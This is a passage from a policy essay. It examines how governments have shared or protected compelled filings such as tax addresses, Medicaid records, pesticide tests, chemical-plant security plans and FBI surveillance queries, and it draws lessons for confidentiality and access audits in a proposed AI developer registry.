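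In the second case, a taxpayers' group, a small-business association and two unions challenged what the agencies had actually done. On 21 November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy and barred further disclosures that did not strictly comply with the statute. Her order bound the IRS but not ICE, which already had the addresses but was not a party to the case. On 5 February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts forbade ICE and DHS to view, copy or use the addresses, which ICE had by then held for six months.

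Later that month, The Washington Post reported that the IRS had released data improperly and had only recently discovered it. The IRS then confirmed this in a sworn statement, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*. On 26 February Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the agency had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as quoted in JURIST's *US federal judge rules IRS violated federal law* (2026).

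At $1,000 each, about 43,000 unlawful disclosures would cost the government about $43 million, before any claim for actual harm. This sum is hypothetical, because the government would surely plead good faith and each taxpayer would have to sue or join a lawsuit. Many of them may not know that ICE has their address, which would make a right to damages of little use to them.

On appeal, the government said there was no policy to challenge. Judge Patricia Millett replied that the sworn statement was "exhibit A", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order. It found two likely violations: the procedure did not require a real address, and it did not restrict the data to people working on the case.

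The judges also approved a requirement that the IRS notify the court before disclosing anything more, because unlawful disclosures would be hard or impossible to undo. They warned, as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, that the IRS was now "on notice twice over" and that its staff face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful violations. That warning may matter more than the injunction, because an official who repeats the practice will find it hard to claim it was an honest mistake.

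The Massachusetts order went before another appeals court on 7 October 2026. According to Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could allow disclosure of nearly anyone's tax returns.

The Washington rulings are broadly compatible because one upheld an agreement to follow the statute, and the other blocked a procedure that did not follow it. An agreement that repeats the law will nearly always survive a challenge to its wording, so outsiders need evidence of what officials do under it. In this case, the evidence came from emails that a judge ordered produced and from a newspaper's sources. A company worried about DIGIT would need the same kind of evidence, which a published sharing agreement would not provide.

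### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025, between ICE's first request and the April agreement, President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". The order told agency heads to give designated federal officials prompt access to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also told them to make it easier for agencies to share and combine their data, and sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

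The order applied only as far as the law allowed, and a president can't repeal section 6103 by signing an order. But it did affect rules below the level of statute, because it required agencies to review their own guidance and remove whatever stood in the way of sharing. The IRS's rule against requests for addresses alone was this kind of guidance, although it still appeared in a version of the manual dated ten days after the agreement with ICE. Promises in manuals, notices and press releases are easy to make and about as easy to withdraw. If DIGIT protected Larkmoor's filings only through an internal policy, a governor could quickly remove that protection.

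### Medicaid records

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it and the federal government pays much of the cost. Federal law requires each state to restrict the use of applicants' information to running the programme. But the states send their records to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services so that it can check the spending.

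In June 2025 that agency gave DHS the records of enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. The Associated Press revealed the transfer within days and reported that political appointees had overruled agency staff who objected on legal grounds, giving them less than an hour to hand over the data. A broader agreement in July let ICE search the records of about 79 million people. ICE staff could view the records only during office hours and could not download them, but they could write down addresses.

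Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria barred DHS from using their residents' data for immigration enforcement. He relied more on how the agencies had acted than on any absolute ban. Since 2013 ICE had had a public policy of not using health-coverage applications to deport people, and the agencies had dropped such assurances without a reasoned explanation.

The agencies then wrote one. In December Chhabria let them share basic details, such as addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, about people in the country unlawfully. He found that these details were covered by a 1952 immigration law that entitles the immigration authorities to any federal agency's information on the identity and location of noncitizens. He kept the block on medical information and on the records of citizens and lawful permanent residents.

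The same 1952 law did not give immigration authorities access to tax files, because section 6103 makes them confidential "except as authorized by this title" and so allows only exceptions within the tax code. Medicaid's confidentiality rule was written for the states and has no equivalent phrase to prevent the use of a general immigration power to obtain federal files. Similar wording may be useful to drafters of an AI registry law. A clause that makes filings confidential "except as this Act allows" blocks disclosure under the same legislature's other laws, including older ones that the drafters overlooked. A state legislature can't use such a clause to override a federal statute, and any legislature can later pass a new exception, though it would have to argue for it openly.

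### British patient records

Britain had no equivalent of section 6103, the US law on the confidentiality of tax records, for patients' addresses. NHS Digital, which then held central patient data for England, had for years helped the Home Office, the interior ministry, trace suspected immigration offenders. In 2016 the Home Office made more than 8,000 requests for patients' details. An agreement that took effect in January 2017 put the practice in writing. It allowed the Home Office to ask for a person's last known address, date of birth, GP and date of registration with the health service, but not for medical notes.

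NHS Digital was supposed to weigh the public interest in each disclosure, but almost any immigration offence could outweigh confidentiality, so the test rarely stopped a request. Ministers argued that people using a taxpayer-funded service could not reasonably expect the state to keep a mere address from its immigration officers. Doctors replied that patients give their addresses in confidence, like the rest of their information, and that someone with tuberculosis who stays away from a clinic also endangers other people.

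In January 2018, the House of Commons health committee asked NHS Digital to suspend the arrangement. NHS Digital and ministers refused, and the committee published a highly critical report in April. In May, with a data protection bill before Parliament, the government gave way and limited the tracing to people facing deportation after a serious crime. That spring the press was also reporting heavily on the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had treated lawful residents from the Caribbean as illegal immigrants. The charity Migrants' Rights Network had a lawsuit pending over the agreement, which the government withdrew before any court ruled on it.

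Publicity and Parliament were mainly responsible for this outcome, and the lawsuit added pressure. None of it would have been possible if the agreement had stayed secret. But the timing was also lucky, because the committee had the same arguments in January as in May, and the main change between those months was political.

### The school census

State schools in England send the Department for Education details of their pupils each term. A 2015 agreement allowed the department to search its pupil database for the Home Office and return information such as addresses for up to 1,500 children a month. The Home Office wanted to find families it had lost contact with.

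In autumn 2016 schools began to ask for each child's nationality and country of birth as well. The department said the answers would help it plan for pupils' needs. Campaigners then obtained its agreement with the Home Office and found that an earlier version had provided for sharing nationality data once schools had collected it. The department had by then amended the agreement to rule this out, but many parents still refused to answer, and in 2018 the department dropped both questions.

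This was a limited victory. Publicity stopped the new questions, but the department kept passing on addresses. Parents had been able to refuse the questions because they were new and schools asked them directly, but they had no such chance with addresses that schools already held. Dropping the questions still gives more lasting protection than amending the agreement did, since a later minister could amend the agreement again but can't share answers that schools never collected.

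### The case for sharing

The governments' arguments were stronger than their critics sometimes acknowledge. In the American case, many of the people on ICE's list were under final orders to leave the country. Congress has made it a crime to wilfully stay after such an order, and it included an exception for criminal investigations in section 6103. According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Has No Tax Data Sharing Policy, Government Tells Court*, the government argued that the section *requires* the IRS to hand over addresses once a request meets the conditions. The ruling in the first Washington case largely supports that argument. Having a person's current address can also keep armed officers from going to the old one and confronting whoever lives there now.

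It is less clear that ICE wanted the addresses for prosecutions. The exception doesn't cover deportation, which is a civil matter. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that after the September ruling a DHS spokesperson promised to keep using every legal tool to find and deport people with final removal orders. That is a legitimate aim for a government, but ICE gave a different one on the request form.

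Detecting fraud is a separate and often good reason to compare records. Agencies can find a person enrolled in Medicaid in two states, or benefits that still go to someone who has died. This supports using the data to check eligibility, which is close to the reason it was collected, but not giving the results to a different agency that wants to know where people live.

### Whether people stay away

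Sharing also damages the records that everyone else relies on if people respond by avoiding clinics or not filing returns. In 1982, when the agency that registers men for the draft wanted addresses from the IRS, the Treasury's top lawyer warned that the publicity would make people less willing to give the IRS information.

Direct evidence for 2025 is thin. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, the lead plaintiff in the second case, runs a legal clinic for people on low incomes. It told the court that it represented 14 immigrants who file with a special taxpayer number in 2024 but only one in 2025, when it also held a tenth as many events. The judge accepted this as proof of harm to the Center. It is weak evidence about taxpayers in general because the numbers are tiny, they came from a party to the lawsuit, and immigration raids that year gave people other reasons to stay at home.

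A better study looks at an older programme, Secure Communities, which from 2008 routinely sent immigration authorities the fingerprints of people arrested by local police. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compared places that joined at different times and found that Hispanic households, including those headed by citizens, became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for health insurance. The citizens were not at risk of deportation, but many had relatives who were. The study can't separate the effect of sharing data from that of the deportations that followed, though the distinction makes little difference to a family deciding whether to fill in a form.

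The health committee's evidence on Britain was mostly testimony. Doctors of the World, a charity that runs a clinic in London, described patients who were too afraid to see a GP. Such accounts show that some people avoid care, but not how often this happens.

ICE's request also put trust at risk for very little result, since the IRS found an address for fewer than 4 percent of the people on the list. An AI developer can't skip registration as easily as a frightened patient can skip an appointment, but it can write a shorter risk summary, which officials would find harder to notice than missed appointments.

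### Which safeguard worked

Statutory wording mattered most in the tax case, though people had to enforce it. IRS lawyers refused twice by citing the conditions in section 6103, and judges used the same conditions to stop the third attempt. In the Medicaid case the agencies had broken an assurance more than a statute, so the court could make them explain themselves but could not make them keep the assurance. The British campaigners had little legal wording to rely on and won by embarrassing the government, a tactic that works well when a government is sensitive to public criticism.

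The courts were also slow. The first order against the IRS came 106 days after the agency released the tax addresses, even though the plaintiffs had good lawyers and a detailed statute. Requiring advance notice would have been quicker. The appeals court approved such a requirement only after the release, but a legislature could put one into a registry law from the start, so that any bulk disclosure waits a few weeks while an outside body or a judge reviews it.

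| Case | What stopped or limited the sharing | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| First two tax requests, 2025 | Refusal by IRS lawyers, relying on the statute | Nothing |
| Third tax request, 2025 | Court orders, relying on the statute and helped by a press leak | 47,289 addresses |
| Medicaid records, 2025 | A court order, until the agencies gave their reasons | Basic details of people in the country unlawfully |
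| English patient records, 2018 | Publicity and pressure from Parliament | Thousands of traces in earlier years, and serious criminal cases afterwards |
| English school census, 2016 to 2018 | Publicity and parents' refusals | Addresses, but not nationality |

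## What happened to information that companies and states had to declare

Trade secrets that a company files with the American government can count as property, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A patient or taxpayer does not have this protection for a home address. Whether the company gets paid depends largely on the legal guarantees it had when it handed over the secrets.

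### Pesticide tests filed under three sets of rules

To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such tests. A 1978 law let the EPA use one company's tests when it considered a rival's application, and release most of the safety results to members of the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that this took its property without payment.

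The outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) depended on when Monsanto had filed each test, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

| Date of filing | What the law promised at the time | Claim to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety tests | None |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets or use them for a rival without consent | Possible |
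| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for tests of new active ingredients, but public access to most safety results | None |

The justices agreed that Monsanto's trade secrets were property. They then asked whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep them secret, meaning roughly whether the law had given it good reason to spend money on that assumption. They found that it had such an expectation for the middle period, because Congress had given an "explicit governmental guarantee", but not after 1978, because Monsanto knew the new terms and kept filing.

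For data filed before 1972, Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee secrecy, since the government might later decide that disclosure was in the public interest. The Act offered even less protection against the EPA's own use of the tests. Justice O'Connor dissented in part and would have treated publication of the pre-1972 data as a taking too. Under the majority's view, a prison term for officials who leak AI filings would be useful but would not entitle a developer to compensation if the legislature later opened the files.

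Even with the 1972 promise, Monsanto could not stop the EPA. It could only claim money afterwards, once it had gone through arbitration with the rival that benefited. It also had to show that it had marked the tests as trade secrets when it filed them. This remedy suits a pesticide that sells for decades better than an AI model whose lead over competitors may last a few months, because a court would struggle to put a value on such a short lead.

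Larkmoor's position in New York would be closest to Monsanto's after 1978. The RAISE Act states that DIGIT may forward Larkmoor's risk summaries to any governmental entity, so the company could hardly claim to have expected DIGIT to keep them to itself. It would have a better case if the legislature repealed the public-records exemption in 2029 and published the summaries from 2027. But the Act only exempts the summaries from records requests and requires DIGIT to take reasonable precautions. Larkmoor's claim would be much stronger if the Act expressly banned disclosure, as the 1972 pesticide law did when it prohibited the EPA from publishing trade secrets.

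A government may still have to pay for publishing a company's data even if it announced in advance that it would publish. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to release the lists. The companies had plenty of warning, but in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court still struck the law down as a taking. The lead opinion distinguished Monsanto's case because Monsanto had received a valuable registration in exchange for its data, while Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies nothing comparable. An AI developer would argue that training a model is an ordinary lawful business, like selling cigarettes. A state would answer that frontier models are more like pesticides, which nobody may sell without permission, and this argument gets stronger the more the registry resembles a licence.

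### Security plans that outlived their law

From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required chemical plants to describe their own weaknesses, much as Larkmoor's entry does in its security field. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, any site with enough of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

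The high-risk sites then had to file much more. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, this included where each site kept its security equipment, how it shipped its chemicals, and what fences, locks, alarms and computer defences it had. Companies could also submit the names, birth dates and, in some cases, passport numbers of people with access to restricted areas, so that the government could check them against its terrorist watchlist.

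In return, Congress promised fairly strong confidentiality. The U.S. Code (2023) exempted the files from freedom-of-information requests. To carry out the programme, federal officials could share them with state and local officials who had a need to know and the necessary clearance, but those officials could not release them under a state or local law. New York's Act lacks this last rule.

According to CISA's *Disclosure of Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, each authorised user had a personal number, and anyone about to share a file could ring a help desk to confirm the recipient's number. Officials had to assess the need to know case by case, except in emergencies. Someone who disclosed a file improperly could lose their authorised status or face a civil penalty.

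In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the CFATS programme for two years, but one senator's objection kept the Senate from considering the bill before the summer recess (outlined in the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The programme's legal authority lapsed on 28 July.

Congress had given the section on confidentiality the same expiry date as the rest of the programme. The Federal Register (2024) describes the regulations, which contained the handling rules and the penalties for careless disclosure, as "not currently active". The files probably did not become public as a result, because other laws protect confidential business records, and a court could read the expiry clause, which ends the "authority" under the section, as ending the agency's powers but not its duties. But a plant that had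 disclosed weaknesses in its security should not have to depend on that reading.

The files stayed in place. CISA stopped companies from logging in but did not take the whole system offline until January 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 23 January, almost six months after the lapse, an intruder broke into the agency's remote-access device. Attackers had been exploiting the device's flaws elsewhere since early December, and the manufacturer did not release a patch until 31 January. The intruder installed a program for running commands and accessed it several times over two days before CISA noticed.

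Filings from June 2007 to July 2023 were potentially exposed. CISA (2024) told companies that it had found no sign that the intruder had copied anything or moved beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. These are good reasons to think the data stayed confidential, but the agency could not rule out unauthorised access, and it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. Nobody has published the number of plants whose files an intruder opened, which may be zero.

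The companies learned the details slowly. Officials confirmed the intrusion to reporters in March, but the first official notice came in June, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. A plant manager told in January would have had five more months to change the locks and alarms described in the files.

The people on the vetting lists were even harder to reach, because CISA had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked the companies to warn them voluntarily and without payment. Collecting little data was still the right policy, because an intruder could not steal addresses the agency didn't have. But a registry that leaves out contact details should require companies to keep them and pass on any warning.

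The vetting programme checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, according to a department letter that GAO reprints. The vetting may have been worthwhile if even one of the 13 was planning an attack. Chemical companies told GAO that losing it was their biggest security problem since the lapse. But the vetting also meant holding personal details of about half a million people who were not on the list.

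In July 2023 the agency could have moved the files within days to a machine with no internet connection. Deleting everything would have been hard to defend, because the House had just voted almost unanimously to continue the programme. A National Archives schedule for at least some of the system's records allowed the agency to keep them for six years after a user's account closed, or longer if it still needed them for security. Neither the expiry of the law nor this schedule required anyone to decide in 2023 whether the files should stay online.

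By September 2026, GAO could not use the inspection data either, because CISA no longer kept it in a form that auditors could readily review. An AI registry law with an expiry date should therefore state who must move or delete the files when it expires, and what auditors can see before that happens. The duty of confidentiality should continue indefinitely.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors from a new body, UNSCOM, destroy them. The inspectors were supposed to serve only the UN, but governments lent most of them and paid their salaries. UNSCOM also depended on those governments for intelligence, including spy-plane photographs.

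In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM intercept messages, but said the purpose was to find hidden weapons. In March, the *Post* reported that a separate American operation had concealed listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote cameras without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied letting any government use it for spying.

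Much of this evidence came from unnamed officials, but some insiders spoke openly. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in 1998, accused the United States of taking over the intelligence work for its own ends. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed inspectors to collect information beyond their mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements. Together, these accounts make it very likely that at least one national intelligence service used the inspections for its own purposes.

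The case is difficult because the officials' defence is partly true. Inspectors believed that the security units protecting Saddam were also hiding his weapons. From an intercepted radio message sent by one of those units, an inspector could learn where documents had gone, and an air force could learn where Saddam slept. A rule limiting the intercepts to disarmament could have restricted who heard the recording afterwards, but inspectors would still have been allowed to make it.

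In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the *Washington Post* that the choice of targets, which included palaces and the headquarters of Saddam Hussein's guards, drew on what UN weapons inspectors had learned. UNSCOM, the inspectors' agency, had withdrawn its staff before the bombing. Iraq never let UNSCOM back, and UN weapons inspectors returned only in November 2002, under a new agency.

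The spying was only part of the cause. Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme for years, and it had called the inspectors spies long before newspapers had evidence of it. But after the newspaper reports, governments that wanted UNSCOM gone, such as Russia's, could repeat the accusation and be largely right. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose staff were on the UN payroll. Hans Blix, who led the new body, insisted that governments should give intelligence to inspectors but not receive it from them.

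An AI registry could become dependent in the same way without anyone planning it. A small office that can't afford to hire people who understand training clusters will be tempted to borrow experts from an intelligence agency. Even if those experts are honest, they will return to the agency knowing everything they read at the registry.

### How the chemical weapons treaty handles secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, while UNSCOM was still operating. Like UNSCOM, it depends on declarations and inspections, but it covers ordinary chemical companies in most of the world. Industry representatives helped shape the rules. Companies declare certain chemicals and plants to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

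The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. Under it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may require only the information it needs to do its job. A government can mark what it submits as confidential, and the OPCW classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff see a document only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

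A government also gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee receives clearance to read confidential information about activities on its territory. Larkmoor has no comparable right in New York.

Any member of the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory if it suspects cheating. Under what the treaty calls managed access, the host can remove papers from desks, cover equipment, switch off screens, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn that a tank holds no nerve agent without learning what it does hold.

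If the host covers something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way, because it still has to prove that it is complying. An inspector of AI systems could work on similar terms. For example, she could learn, without reading the code, whether a training run stayed below a legal limit.

If someone leaks confidential information, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can discipline staff or, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes involving both a state and the organisation. Compensation is the weak point, because the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A company whose secret was leaked could therefore not recover its losses from the organisation.

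No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so managed access remains largely untested in the hostile conditions it was written for. The dispute commission appears never to have decided a case, which could mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well or that companies don't find out when it fails to.

The OPCW has also faced threats from outside that need-to-know access rules would not have stopped. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers in a car park beside its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

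The duty of secrecy can also protect the organisation from criticism. Internal documents leaked in 2019 showed that staff had questioned the OPCW's findings on a chemical attack in the Syrian city of Douma. An inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, but their supporters called them whistleblowers. Even if the OPCW was right about Douma, there is a case for giving staff a protected way to report that a secret file contradicts a public finding. An AI registry would need this too, particularly if it published reassuring summaries of risk reports that nobody outside could read.

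Some governments have required part of the inspectors' work to be done in their own country. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that samples taken in the United States would not go to foreign laboratories. This protects American companies, but other countries can ask for the same condition, and inspectors would then rely on laboratories in the country they were inspecting.

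The annex also lets rival governments see some declared data, because members are entitled to enough of one another's data to judge compliance. Each member must protect what it receives, but the OPCW has little power over a foreign ministry that fails to protect it.

### Registers of company owners

Most of the information in the registers considered so far was secret. In 2018, by contrast, the European Union required member states to let anyone look up the "beneficial owners" of companies, the people who ultimately own or control them, so that outsiders could help detect money laundering.

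Journalists led by *Le Monde* soon copied Luxembourg's register into a searchable database, which they used in 2021 to trace the owners of thousands of investment companies. Some owners objected, including one who asked for an exemption because he feared being kidnapped when he travelled. The register's administrators refused his request.

On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule on general public access. The judges held that anyone in the world could use the entries to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments, and that the person could do little once others had copied the entries. They accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions on privacy, but found that open access went further than was strictly necessary. Before 2018, members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" to get access. The European Commission had dropped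 that test partly because it was hard to define, but the Court held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers almost at once, and several other countries followed. Transparency International and similar groups objected that the ruling would set investigations back by years. Their best argument was that a journalist often finds a suspicious company by browsing or comparing thousands of entries, so she can't explain in advance why she needs any particular one. She may also have to justify her request to officials in a country whose politicians she is investigating.

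The Court had recognised that the press and anti-corruption groups have a legitimate interest in this information. The EU wrote this into a directive in 2024 and gave member states until 10 July 2026 to apply it. Journalists, academics and civil-society groups working on money laundering no longer have to prove an interest in each company. An authority checks their role, and other countries' registers should then recognise the decision.

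The directive also requires registers to record who has consulted an entry. Owners can ask for this information, but the register must not identify journalists or campaigners to them. Without that exception, a money launderer could use the access log to find out who was investigating him. The exception is a sensible model for AI registries, where a company might use the log to discover that an official was looking into an employee's complaint.

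The ruling protects individuals and would not have helped Larkmoor hide its compute figures. New York's list of shareholders is more like the European registers, although European courts have no jurisdiction over it. DIGIT could give reporters who cover AI companies access to the names without publishing them online.

### Registering chips and training runs across borders

An international AI registry would combine most of these problems. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to stop the race to build AI smarter than people, published a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and his colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require developers to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to an international body, and would ban larger runs, including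 Larkmoor's, which would be 300 times over the limit.

States would also have to find and register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and move them into facilities that the body could monitor. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so Larkmoor's cluster, at 10^20, is equal to about 100,000 of them. Sixteen would take roughly two years at full speed to reach the ceiling, so the low threshold makes sense if the aim is to prevent illegal training. But it would also cover universities and small companies that have never needed to protect anything from a foreign intelligence service.

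McKernon and colleagues could leave data-centre addresses off their form because officials had no clear need for them. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the address is the most important field in the register, because inspectors clearly need it to look for undeclared chips. The register therefore has to include it, and protecting it depends more on the rules about who can access it.

The draft makes the location field unusually dangerous because it would allow members to sabotage or attack facilities that threatened to produce superintelligence. Its supporters would say that the ban is worthless without a credible threat of this kind. But a government deciding whether to declare its clusters would know that it was giving their coordinates to possible attackers, and its generals would raise Arkin's argument about the bombing of Iraq.

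States could also pass their own intelligence to the treaty body and ask for challenge inspections. The body would probably need this help, because a country that is cheating won't register its secret cluster. Blix's one-way rule and staff on the body's own payroll would therefore be essential. However, few people understand large training clusters, and most of them work for the companies or governments the body would inspect.

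The Chemical Weapons Convention is a reasonable starting point for the confidentiality rules. A state could receive notice before anyone was cleared to read its registry entries. Inspectors could count chips and check how heavily they were being used while the host kept its screens covered. For a declared training run, inspectors would often need to know only whether it stayed within the limit, and a cryptographic proof of training might one day show this without revealing the model.

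The comparison with chemical inspections is weaker for AI developers' methods. A chemical inspector can ignore a company's recipe for a new paint because it has nothing to do with weapons. In AI, a technique that trains a model with a tenth of the usual computing power is a valuable trade secret, but it may also let someone build a dangerous model while staying below the treaty's computing ceiling. Inspectors would need to know about it to set the ceiling properly. A leak could help others evade the treaty as well as cost the inventor money, and if the treaty copied the OPCW's exemption from liability, the inventor would receive no compensation.

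The drafters would also have to plan for a major power leaving the treaty. That state would keep any copies of the register it had received and would have strong reason to study them. The central body could reduce this risk by letting national officials read other countries' entries only on its premises, without taking copies. The officials would still remember some addresses, but probably not thousands.

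## What audits of access records have found

Most of the misuse described so far was discovered through leaks, lawsuits or historians' archival research, sometimes decades later. An access audit, which checks how officials used a register, is meant to find misuse while the people responsible are still in their jobs. The best-documented audit covers the FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data. Its reviewers have found many thousands of improper searches, but for a long time they missed one kind because the FBI's software did not record it.

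### How an access audit works

Suppose an official at DIGIT, New York's AI regulator, wants to read Larkmoor's latest risk summary. She logs in with an account that nobody else uses. Before the file opens, she has to type a reason, such as "following up the incident reported on 3 March", preferably with a case number. The software adds a line to the access log with her name, the entry she opened, the time and the reason. Neither she, her manager nor the technician who runs the database can edit that line.

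A reviewer then has to read the log, and might check every query, a random sample, or the ones that look odd, such as repeated views of one company late at night. For each query, the reviewer compares the stated reason with other records. If an official cited an incident at Larkmoor on 3 March but Larkmoor reported none that day, the reviewer asks her to explain the query. The reviewer should not report to the official's boss, who may not want to learn of misuse. At the end of the year the authority publishes how many queries its staff made, how many the reviewer checked, how many were improper and what happened to the staff responsible.

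If staff share a password, the log can't show which of them opened a file. If they don't have to record a reason for opening it, the reviewer can see that an official opened Larkmoor's file but has little basis for deciding whether she should have.

### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the FBI's share of the data includes Americans' messages. FBI staff can search it for an American by name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and be narrow enough to return little else.

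Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI, review these searches and report violations to a special surveillance court. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes what they found. Improper searches rose sharply from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an employee ran a long list of names at once with a single justification. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

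In 2018 the court complained that the FBI, unlike the other agencies with this data, did not make staff write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI added a menu of preset reasons. The court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to stating facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI made staff write the reason themselves. Some staff then found ways to read the results without writing anything, because the software required a reason only after running the search. Since September 2023 it has required the reason before running the search.

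Two other changes in 2021 affected which searches staff ran. The FBI's software had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and some staff didn't realise they were searching it. The FBI made users opt in instead, and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. In 2022 it added senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists. In 2024 Congress required approval for nearly every search for an American and a review of every one within 180 days.

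| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% (calendar year) |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% (calendar year) |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |

The fall in the error rate is probably real, but the figures aren't strictly comparable. The earlier ones come from partial reviews, while since April 2024 the lawyers have checked every search that the FBI labelled as one for an American. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also says that large batches of searches and the pandemic's effect on reviews made the earlier rate fluctuate. The FBI's own auditors found a similar improvement. In their samples, 82 percent of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96 percent of 558 searches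 from July 2021 to March 2022. Those samples also included data from other kinds of surveillance.

The number of searches fell much further than the error rate. Part of the drop is misleading because one investigation of foreign hackers had caused most of the rise in 2021. But the court compared two three-month periods and concluded that the new default was the only apparent explanation for the decline between them. A registry could easily copy this default. DIGIT's software could open a short description of a filing first and require a separate request for the test results.

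The most detailed figures cover the year to April 2025. Reviewers checked about 9,089 searches for Americans, counting repeats of the same search term, and found that 127 broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user ignored a limit on the search, and 18 because the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most people would call only those 18, or 0.2 percent of the searches checked, unjustified.

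The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the National Security Division's judgments instead of re-examining individual searches. Those judgments can be disputed. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), a privacy group's account of an earlier watchdog report, says that FBI and department lawyers often disagreed about basic definitions. A registry law should define improper queries before anyone counts them.

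### Sanctions and side effects

An FBI employee whose negligence leads to an improper search loses access until retrained. After a second case within two years, a lawyer must approve all of that employee's searches for at least two weeks. A third case can end access permanently. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

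So many of the recent errors were misspelled names that a figure much higher than six out of 800 would have been strange. The low figure might still look lenient, especially as a senior FBI official makes the decision.

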